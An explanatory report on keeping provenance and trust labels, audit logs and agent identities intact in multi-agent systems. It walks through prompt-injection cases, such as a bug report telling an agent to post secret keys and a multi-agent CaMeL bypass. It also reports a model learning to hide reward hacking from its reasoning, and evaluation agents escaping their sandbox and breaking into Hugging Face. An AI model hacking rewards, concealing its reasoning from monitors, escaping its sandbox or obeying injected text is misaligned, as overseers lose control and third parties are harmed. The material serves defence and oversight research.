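A *label* here is a note about where a piece of data came from or how far to trust it. Labels written into text often disappear when one agent summarises the text for another. Labels that the surrounding program stores separately can survive any rewording, but only while the data stays inside that program.

Suppose the water company's agent reads an email claiming that a laboratory has cleared the water. It notes, "Unverified: the lab reportedly authorises lifting the boil-water notice." A second agent shortens this to "Lifting the notice is authorised" and passes it to a third, which checks actions before they happen. Nobody has tried to remove the "Unverified" label, but it never reaches the third agent, which needs it to check the action properly.

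### How "unverified" disappears

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how this loss changes decisions. Hu wrote 40 risky requests that were acceptable only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data, and 16 harmless ones. Eleven language models acted as safety monitors and approved or refused each request. Nine were open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the other two were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

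Each monitor saw every request in four versions: without any claim of authorisation, with a claim marked "unverified", with a bare claim, and with a claim marked "verified". These are the shares of risky requests that five of the monitors approved:

| Monitor | No claim | "Unverified" | Bare claim | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
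| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | over 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | over 99% | 100% |

The monitors treated a bare claim almost exactly like a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B differed in that it accepted any mention of authorisation, even one marked "unverified". Six of the eleven monitors approved about 65% or more of the requests marked "unverified", so preserving the label would do little to stop them from approving such requests.

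The bare version also left out which agent had made the claim, but naming the source is a poor substitute for warning that nobody has checked the claim. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky requests when the note read "requester-reported" and 16% when it read "unverified".

Hu measured how often ordinary handovers drop the warning by having two other language models judge 60 summaries and 250 notes from memory compressors, which shorten what an agent stores for later. The summarisers lost the warning in 10–13% of cases, or 17% counting those that only weakened it. The compressors lost it in 36–90% of cases, depending on the model. One note read, "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization."

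Hu then ran a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor in sequence. Across three monitors, approval of risky requests rose from 0–5% with the warning intact to 57–81% after the handovers. But the monitors weren't good judges even with the warning, when they also refused 47–100% of the harmless requests. After the handovers they refused none of the harmless requests, so the chain had made them less cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

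A better summariser raised the share of summaries that kept the wording from 59% to 98%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to state the authorisation first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for two models, made a third perform worse and led Llama to refuse nearly all the harmless requests.

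Most of these models were small, and Hu wrote the requests by hand, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current systems. Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the specific claim, where the monitor can read it directly, but did not build such a system.

### Labels kept outside the text

Computer security has long used a similar method, called *information-flow control*. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, places current work on agents in this tradition, which includes Dorothy Denning's work from 1976. The program that runs the agent attaches labels to data, updates them as data is combined and checks them before any sensitive action. The language model cannot edit the labels.

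Most systems track who may see the data and how far to trust it, which *SPA* (2026) calls confidentiality and integrity. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label for each property. Combining private and public data gives private data, and combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data.

Labels can also list the people who may read data or may have influenced it, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read and edit one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read and edit another. Only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both files, because only they may read both, but all four people may have influenced it.

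The main use of such labels in agents is to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. An attacker files a report containing a line that tells the agent to open a file of secret keys and post its contents publicly. The agent starts with trusted, public instructions and makes three tool calls:

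| Tool call | Label on the result | Label on everything read so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the bug report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| 2. Read the file of keys | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| 3. Post a comment | None, because the call never runs | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because comments accept only public data |

If the attacker had instead asked the agent to change one of the project's files, the program would have blocked that for a different reason. It doesn't let the file-writing tool run once the model has read anything untrusted.

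The model may have fallen for the trick completely. But the program labels the comment according to what the model has read, not what the comment contains, so rewording the keys wouldn't have changed the label. This is an advantage over filters that inspect only the outgoing text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that this kind of tracking can catch paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references.

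### Why labels pile up

A program can follow a number that it copies from one spreadsheet cell to another. It can't tell which of the thousands of words in a prompt led a model to write a particular sentence. One line in an email could change an entire answer without any of its own words appearing there. The safe rule is therefore to give the model's output the combined label of everything it read:

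label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n)

The symbol ⊔, called "join", stands for the most restrictive combination. In an ordinary agent, the output becomes part of the conversation that the model reads at the next step, so the label can only stay the same or become more restrictive. If one document in ten is untrusted and an agent reads 20 chosen at random, the chance that at least one is untrusted is 88%. Once the agent has read an untrusted document, everything it writes afterward counts as untrusted too.

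*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for what happens when every piece of data ends up with nearly every label, so the labels no longer help distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. Costa and colleagues saw this effect on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. When they added labels and rules to an ordinary agent, its success rate fell from 99% to 38% on banking tasks and from 93% to 20% on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging app.

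Researchers have proposed less restrictive rules. One method looks for the few documents that matter to an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so the answer needn't inherit the other documents' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries from each source.

### How FIDES and CaMeL limit the pile-up

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps restricted data from the main model. If a tool returns an untrusted email, the program stores the text in a variable, a named slot in its memory, and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then call a tool to send the variable's contents to a colleague without reading them, so the decision to send remains trusted even though the message is untrusted.

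If the email needs to be summarised first, a second model without access to any tools does so, and its summary goes into another variable. When the next step depends on what the email contains, such as whether it asks for a meeting, FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker might still cause the wrong answer, but can't fit new instructions into it.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A second model, again without tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter (software that runs the program) tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The labels therefore build up on individual values instead of on the whole conversation.

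Suppose an agent's plan is to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. Hidden instructions in the channel can't add a step to the plan, but they might replace Bob's address with an attacker's. The address is labeled with the channel as its source, so a rule that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would block the message. The rule would also block the message if the address really were Bob's, which is one reason these systems fail at legitimate tasks.

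### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with and without labels and rules, and then tested FIDES with the same rules. All three versions used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
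| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent and none against either version with rules. FIDES was therefore no more secure than the ordinary agent with rules added, but it usually completed more tasks. Travel was the exception, because the rules blocked few travel tasks to begin with and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

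Some of the lost tasks were ones a secure agent should refuse. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want. Counting these refusals as failures in the benchmark overstates how much the protection reduces the agent's usefulness.

Estimates for CaMeL vary more. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the main result from CaMeL's developers was that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without protection. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* presents a competing system, and the test required changes to CaMeL's code, so the set-up may explain part of the gap. Results also depend on the choice of rules. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy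 checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

The second model and the extra planning also use more computation. *AgentSys* (2026) reported that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo, about seven times the 0.82 million used by an unprotected agent. For 17 computer-operation tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reported that paid models cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

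Several systems from 2026 try to reduce these drawbacks or strengthen the guarantee. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before it runs. For example, if a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, CaMeLoT rejects it before the agent carries out any earlier steps and asks the model for a corrected plan. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports task success in a similar range to CaMeL's, using a single model loop instead of a separate planner. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a programming language whose tracking rules they had proved correct by computer. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

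### An identity written into the words

All these systems need the program's records. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, ask what an auditor could learn without them. Their method gives each agent its own watermark, so that the text itself shows which agent wrote which passage:

1. Before an agent writes a token, the software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding token.
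2. It slightly raises or lowers the score of each token, following a pattern specific to that agent.
3. An auditor who holds every agent's key scores the finished text against each one, averaging over windows of 64 tokens.
4. The auditor looks for the points where a different key begins to fit best, and treats them as changes of author.

In conversations between four to six agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Giving each agent its own green list did nearly as well, at 79–83%. A language model guessing from the text alone was right for 19–32%.

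The recovered identities were less useful for finding out which agent had caused a failure. With complete records, the best method identified the responsible agent in 54% of cases. When Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names, this fell to 4%, and using the identities recovered from the watermarks raised it to only 24%.

Translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, and doing the same with Chinese lowered it by more than 5. Replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6 points. In these tests, the auditor knew where each agent's passage began and ended.

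The method assumes that every agent applies its own key honestly and that a trusted auditor holds all the keys. Nian and colleagues leave forged and deliberately suppressed marks outside their scope. The method attributes each passage to the registered agent whose key fits best, so unless the auditor sets a minimum score, it could attribute text from a nonparticipating company's agent to a registered one.

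A more basic problem is that in many systems the last agent rewrites what the others produced, whereas the experiments joined the agents' contributions end to end. The last agent's key would then mark every word, just as Claude's watermark marks a translation of somebody else's text. Even identifying the author perfectly wouldn't restore the missing word "unverified".

### Where tracking stops

A label kept by the program survives when the text is rewritten because it doesn't depend on the wording, but the program has to track the data everywhere it goes. Garby and colleagues found two places where CaMeL failed to do this.

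Labels can miss at least two kinds of leak. The first can occur when a program leaves a value unchanged. For example, a program might start with the public value "rich: yes" and change it to "no" only if a customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program doesn't change the value, so it stays labeled public even though it now reveals something about the balance. The second can occur when a loop outside the tracked part of the system retries blocked plans. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough retries could reveal all of it.

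Passing information between agents creates a larger gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database held a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents treated this instruction as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then placed the summary inside its request to the third agent, which handles messages and treats whatever the coordinator sends as instructions from its user. The third agent therefore wrote a new plan that included the extra email.

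Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, sends instructions and data through separate channels and passes the labels along with the data. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Attacks can therefore exploit the gap between agents, but those in the benchmark seldom did. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, although the drop was modest for the strongest models.

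This remedy works when one organisation runs all the agents or when everyone involved has agreed on a format. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that controls move out of an organisation's reach as its agents begin to deal with other organisations' agents. The same is true of labels. If an employee pastes a summary into an email to someone at another company, the label stays in the first company's program, and the recipient gets only the words.

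What happens next depends on how the receiving program treats unlabelled data. In the experimental version of FIDES that Microsoft released in May 2026, unlabelled tools count as trusted and public by default. A private, untrusted document could therefore leave the system, come back through such a tool and appear safe. Microsoft is considering a stricter default that would treat unlabelled tools as untrusted. That would close this route but restrict even more data.

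Signatures could let some labels pass from one system to another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from a known source might justify fewer restrictions. But a signed label, like a content credential, is lost when someone copies only the words. If the water company's agent tells the town council that "lifting the notice is authorised", the council's agent needs the verification status in a separate signed field, and a rule to treat the claim as unverified if that field is missing.

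## What must be recorded to oversee an agent itself?

Overseeing an agent requires records that connect each action to the running copy of the agent that took it, the event that prompted it and the person or organisation that authorised it. Someone other than the agent has to write these records, because an agent's own account can leave things out. A company can already keep most of these records within its own systems, but few agents on the open web even identify themselves.

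### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

Suppose the boil-water notice is genuine, and Maya, a manager at the water company, sets up an agent to buy bottled water for residents. A supplier might want to know whose agent it is, what it may do and how to report a problem with it. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, certification and agent IDs to answer such questions.

*Identity binding* would tie Maya's verified identity to the agent or to particular actions it takes. Chan and colleagues compare this to a number plate, which links a car to a driver through a registry. The link can also cover other parties, such as Maya's colleague who reviews the agent's purchases and the company that employs them both. Without this link, one person can pose as many people. Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming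 it from many fake accounts.

*Certification* means attaching claims to an agent that other people can check, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without asking and whether it deletes sensitive information afterwards. A certificate's reliability depends on how well the claims are checked. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks, and an economist found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't. Claims about behaviour also go out of date as an agent runs, so someone must be able to revoke them.

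An *agent ID* is a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent. It can also hold the agent's certificates and a link to the identity behind it. It needs cryptographic protection because otherwise anyone could copy it and act under it.

### Why the ID has to identify a running instance

If a record names only the model, someone investigating Maya's purchase can't tell from it which agent made the purchase. Other customers use the same model, and if her agent starts a helper, the helper may run on it too. The operator also needs to be able to stop one faulty agent without shutting down the others built on the same model.

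*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can copy and retire software agents at machine speed, leaving thousands that are structurally identical. A copy shares the original's memory up to the moment of copying, but the two may then do different things. If both kept the same ID, the log would appear to describe one agent doing two jobs at once, so the copy needs its own ID and a pointer to the original.

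The record should still identify the model, because an operator can replace it without changing the agent's ID. Ramil and colleagues worry that someone could register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly switch to a malicious model. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software in data centres, confirms which container (an isolated unit of software) is running, but not which model is running inside it. A hash of the model in the agent's registration doesn't help much either, unless someone checks it against the model in use.

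Ramil and colleagues propose comparing the agent's behaviour with a stored profile. They prove that this detects a model swap under certain assumptions, which may be hard to meet. The same agent can behave very differently when comparing water suppliers than when writing code, so its behaviour on an unusual task could be mistaken for a change of model.

Existing identifiers are only partly enough to track an agent. Many online services issue OAuth tokens, which let a program use someone's account without knowing the password. Chan and colleagues note that each token works for one service, so it can't link an agent's activity across several services or a helper to the agent that started it. An internet address can change, and several users may share one.

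### Rebuilding a delegation chain

Maya authorises a planning agent, P-17, to spend up to $5,000 on bottled water before 18:00. P-17 starts a buying agent, B-42, and allows it one purchase of up to $3,000. B-42 then calls a payment tool and pays a supplier $2,800. The log needs at least these fields:

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:00 | 09:04 | 09:11:02 | 09:11:03 |
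| Who acted | Maya's account | P-17 | B-42 | Payment tool |
| Model and version | None | P-17's model | B-42's model | None |
| Caused by | None | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
| Authority used | Maya's job at the company | Permission 1 | Permission 2 | Permission 2 |
| Action | Starts P-17 and grants permission 1: bottled water, up to $5,000, until 18:00 | Starts B-42 and grants permission 2 under permission 1: one purchase, up to $3,000, until 12:00 | Asks to pay the supplier $2,800 | Pays the supplier $2,800 |
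| Result | P-17 is running | B-42 is running | Tool accepts the request | Receipt 501 |
| Written by | Company login system | Program running P-17 | Program running B-42 | Payment service |

An investigator who starts with receipt 501 can follow the "caused by" field back to B-42's request, then to P-17 and finally to Maya. Without that field, the investigator could get no further than B-42, which may have existed for only ten minutes. If the company had 40 planning agents running that morning, the investigator couldn't tell from the times alone which of them had started B-42.

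The permissions let the investigator check whether each step was allowed. Permission 2 should never allow more than permission 1, but checking each link separately can miss overspending. If P-17 starts two buying agents with limits of $3,000 each, and each spends $2,800, both stay within their limits but together spend $5,600, which is more than Maya allowed. To prevent this, the software has to add up everything that any agent spends under permission 1.

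The chain also breaks if the agents log in as Maya. The payment service would then record that Maya had paid, with no sign of P-17 or B-42. In the mathematical proof project mentioned earlier, Git likewise recorded most of the agents' commits under human accounts. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, recommends that an agent identify itself as an agent and separately prove whom it is acting for.

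Even a complete chain of permissions may not explain a bad purchase. If the supplier's web page contained a hidden instruction to choose the most expensive brand, every permission would still be valid. To find the cause, the investigator needs to know what B-42 read before it paid, so the log should also keep the data that tools return to the agent, or at least a hash of each item and its storage location.

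How much detail to record depends partly on what is practical. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could link every mouse click to an agent, and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. For Maya's purchase, one entry for "compared prices on this page" would probably be enough, but the payment needs its own entry.

### Where to write the log

At least four parties could write entries about B-42: the agent itself, which can keep notes as it works, the *runtime*, the tool or service that receives a request, and the model's provider. The runtime is the program that runs the model in its loop. Reid and colleagues call it the harness, and explain that it turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model.

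| Who writes it | What the log can contain | What it leaves out | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its plan, its stated reasons and its summary of what it did | Anything it doesn't mention or gets wrong | The agent, and anyone who can edit its files |
| The runtime | Every tool call that passes through it, the data that came back, new agents and human approvals | Actions by programs that the agent started outside the runtime, and whatever happens inside another company's service | The operator's administrators, and the agent if it can reach the log |
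| The tool or service | The requests it received, the credentials that came with them and what it did in response | The agent's reasons, its activity elsewhere and the agents above it, unless the request included their IDs | The service's staff |
| The model provider | The text that the model received and its replies, including the tool calls it asked for | Whether the runtime carried out those calls, and any work by other companies' models or by models on private computers | The provider's staff |

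The runtime is the most useful place for a single log, since it handles both the model's requests and the results. But the operator usually controls the runtime and may be the one under investigation. A provider's log is more independent, though it would show only the model's request to pay $2,800, not whether any money moved.

An agent may also be able to change a log on the machine where it works. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents and includes only those with write access to a computer. A safer design sends each entry straight to separate storage, where the agent's account can add entries but not edit or delete them. That storage also needs good protection. Google warns in its security guidance for agents that logs can contain sensitive inputs, which makes them worth stealing and adds to the privacy risks of keeping them.

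Separate logs are most valuable when an investigator can compare them. Suppose the provider and the runtime both recorded a request for $2,800, while the payment service recorded one for $8,200. The investigator would then need to find out whether something changed the amount between the runtime and the service, or whether one of the logs is false. But if the same administrator could edit all three logs, agreement between them would do little to show that they were accurate.

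For this comparison to work, the logs must share an identifier. If the runtime includes the number of entry 3 in its request and the payment service copies that number into its own log, an investigator can match the two entries immediately. Otherwise, the investigator has to match them by time and amount, which might fit several payments on a busy morning.

### What a hash chain can reveal

A *hash chain* makes it harder to change a log after the event. The logging software calculates a new hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

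h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and h_i is the resulting hash. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0. In Maya's log, h_1 depends on her authorisation, h_2 on h_1 and the start of B-42, and so on. The last hash, h_4, therefore depends on all four entries.

Suppose someone later changes Maya's limit from $5,000 to $50,000. This changes h_1, which changes h_2, h_3 and h_4. If an auditor kept the original h_4, it won't match the new one. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the entries until there is something to investigate, so the company can hand over the hash without revealing what its agents have been doing.

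The outside copy is essential because someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash. This takes a computer almost no time, and the altered chain would still be consistent.

| What someone does to the log | An outsider holds the latest hash | Nobody outside holds a hash |
|---|---|---|
| Changes, removes or reorders old entries | Revealed | Revealed only if they don't recalculate the later hashes |
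| Deletes the newest entries | Revealed | Not revealed |
| Replaces the entire log | Revealed | Not revealed |
| Never records an action | Not revealed | Not revealed |
| Records something false at the time | Not revealed | Not revealed |

A log entry has no outside protection until the company next sends out a hash. If it sends one every hour on the hour, someone could delete the 09:11 payment and rebuild the end of the chain at any time before 10:00 without leaving a mismatch. A dishonest company could also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor, and the auditors would notice only if they compared hashes.

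Hashing a log cannot reveal actions missing from it, so an investigator needs another source to find them. For instance, if the payment service received 12 requests from B-42 and the runtime recorded 11, one is missing from the runtime's log.

The company could also make omissions harder by having the payment tool refuse any request that lacks proof that the logging system has already stored an entry for it. Like refusing to install software without a build record, this works only where someone enforces it. If B-42 could type a card number into the supplier's website, it could pay without the tool.

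### An agent's account of its own conduct

Suppose agent B-42 writes, "I compared three suppliers and chose the cheapest," but the runtime's log shows that it opened only one supplier's page. A hash chain would preserve both entries equally well, but only the runtime's entry is evidence of what the agent did, because the agent's sentence is just another output.

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced model check both the actions and the chain of thought of another. Reading the chain of thought can help a lot because a model may openly write that it plans to cheat on a test, which is much easier to notice than the cheating itself.

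Training can make this evidence less reliable. Google researchers were studying *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, they accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut.

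Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. Over the same period, the share of its shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

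These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all tasks. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126. The number left unmentioned in the model's reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring only the wording of the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

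Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty did not depend on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although two runs are not many, and large production models may respond differently.

The researchers could measure the silent shortcuts only because they had the solutions as well as the reasoning. Their figures would still omit any shortcut that left no recognisable sign in either, so the true share of silent ones could be higher.

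Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep written reasoning reliable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning says. Better base models and some design changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

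Developers may also be slow to notice. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. The AI Security Institute's pre-release testing also suggests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Logs should still include the agent's reasoning. At the end of Google's run, the model was mentioning nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. An agent's statement that it is about to cheat is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't cheat, just as a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote a text. A log should therefore keep the agent's explanation in a separate field from the actions that the runtime or the tool recorded. Investigators would find both useful after incidents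 such as the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they need to establish what an agent did and, if possible, why.

### How many agents identify themselves to websites?

The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 agents as of the end of 2025. Developers had published both a stable *user-agent string* and the range of internet addresses the agent used for only 7 of them. A user-agent string is a short text that identifies a program to a website, such as the name of a browser. Anyone can copy it, so a website also needs the list of addresses to check it against.

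Only one of the 30, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical rules. It works like this:

1. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. Its software uses the private key to sign each request the agent sends to a website.
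3. The website checks the signature with the public key. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid one.

*Web Bot Auth* applies this method to automated visitors. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains how the company, which handles traffic for many websites, uses it to recognise "signed agents". These are agents that act mainly for individual users, run on a platform that signs their requests, and follow Cloudflare's policy. A website that relies on Cloudflare doesn't have to check the signatures itself.

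A valid signature could show the water supplier that a request came from ChatGPT Agent's platform. It would not identify B-42, P-17 or Maya unless the request also contained an instance ID and a permission. The platform could look up the session in its own records, but the supplier would have to ask the platform to do so.

The supplier can learn almost nothing from a missing signature, because the visitor may be a person, an ordinary program or one of the many agents that don't sign. The AI Agent Index website reports that developers designed some agents to get past anti-bot protections and browse like people, which makes them harder to identify. It also reports that most agents in the index didn't disclose by default that they were AI, and that there are no established standards for how agents should behave on the web.

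Current adoption is probably higher than these figures. They are almost a year old, and Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence and didn't test what the agents sent. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. An agent might therefore have signed its requests without the researchers knowing, though a signature is of limited use if the company doesn't tell websites how to check it.

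### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies now broadly agree that agents need identities of their own. In 2026, NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's cybersecurity centre is working on how organisations can identify agents, verify their identity and control what they may do. Singapore's framework for agents asks organisations to track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. China is developing national standards for agent identity codes and registration. Its internet regulator wants a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and certificates. Separate legal rules already require some AI systems to keep logs.

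The technical work mostly extends existing login systems. Proposed additions to OAuth would give an agent its own credential and keep it separate from the user's throughout a chain of delegation. The credential would cover only certain actions, expire after a set time and be unusable by another agent. In Maya's case, B-42 would receive permission for one purchase before 12:00 and could not pass it on.

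Short-lived agents make this harder. If B-42 exists for ten minutes, nobody will fill in a form to register it, so P-17's runtime has to issue its credential automatically. Other agents keep running after the person who authorised them has logged out or left the company. The organisation then has to decide whether the agents' permissions expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval.

Cloud companies already sell parts of such a system. Google Cloud gives each agent its own identity and ties its credentials to the environment where it runs, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. Connections to tools have also become more uniform. According to the AI Agent Index, 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced as a common way to connect agents to tools and data. The protocol can carry credentials showing on whose behalf an agent is acting, but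 not all 20 agents necessarily use it this way, and the tools may not keep a record when they do.

Adoption is slow partly because an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Chan and colleagues add that a website can't easily require one from every automated visitor, because ordinary software has none. A payment service that deals only with agents could require IDs now, but a water supplier whose website also serves people, search engines and price-comparison tools would risk turning away customers.

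What the water company can record also depends on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. P-17 and B-42 belong to the water company, so it can require every field in the log. If it buys through a marketplace, the marketplace's rules could require all sellers' agents to provide IDs and keep matching entries. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill, and this gap is widest in open environments. If an unknown supplier's agent sends B-42 an unsigned message there, the water company can log the message and the address it came from, but may be unable to find out who runs the agent.

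## Can someone who sees only the effects find the agent behind them?

Someone who sees only the effects can sometimes find the agent behind them, but usually only if the company that hosts the agent's model searches its records. The company needs something to search for, and the agent's actions often don't provide it.

In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both companies opened investigations, but neither knew until 20 July that they were looking for the same agents.

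### How two investigations met

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran on its models with some safeguards turned off. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online, searched for the test's answers and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff had used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials (passwords and access keys) the intruder had touched. They could also tell that a system of autonomous agents had run the whole operation from many short-lived sandboxes, but they didn't know which model it used. If it was a hosted model with its safeguards circumvented, some provider had an account on record and probably a log, but if it was a model that anyone can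 download, there might be no provider to ask.

OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer. It wanted to know whether the incident had affected its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. OpenAI says nothing connected this activity with Hugging Face at the time. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026)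 describes this exchange as the point when OpenAI realised the two incidents were one. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

The match depended on some credentials, a server name and a storage account that the agents had happened to leave behind. The attack traffic contained no standard identifier that Hugging Face could have used to find out whom to call. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents were attacking OpenAI's own internal networks from 13 to 19 July, so a quicker match might have stopped them days earlier.

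### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's systems and staff noticed parts of the problem well before Hugging Face did. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity that responders traced to the ExploitGym evaluation. On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

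A third warning came on 5 July, when responders found that someone or something had taken control of an internal server. They removed the access and fixed the weakness, but the people leading the response didn't know how important the message board was. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

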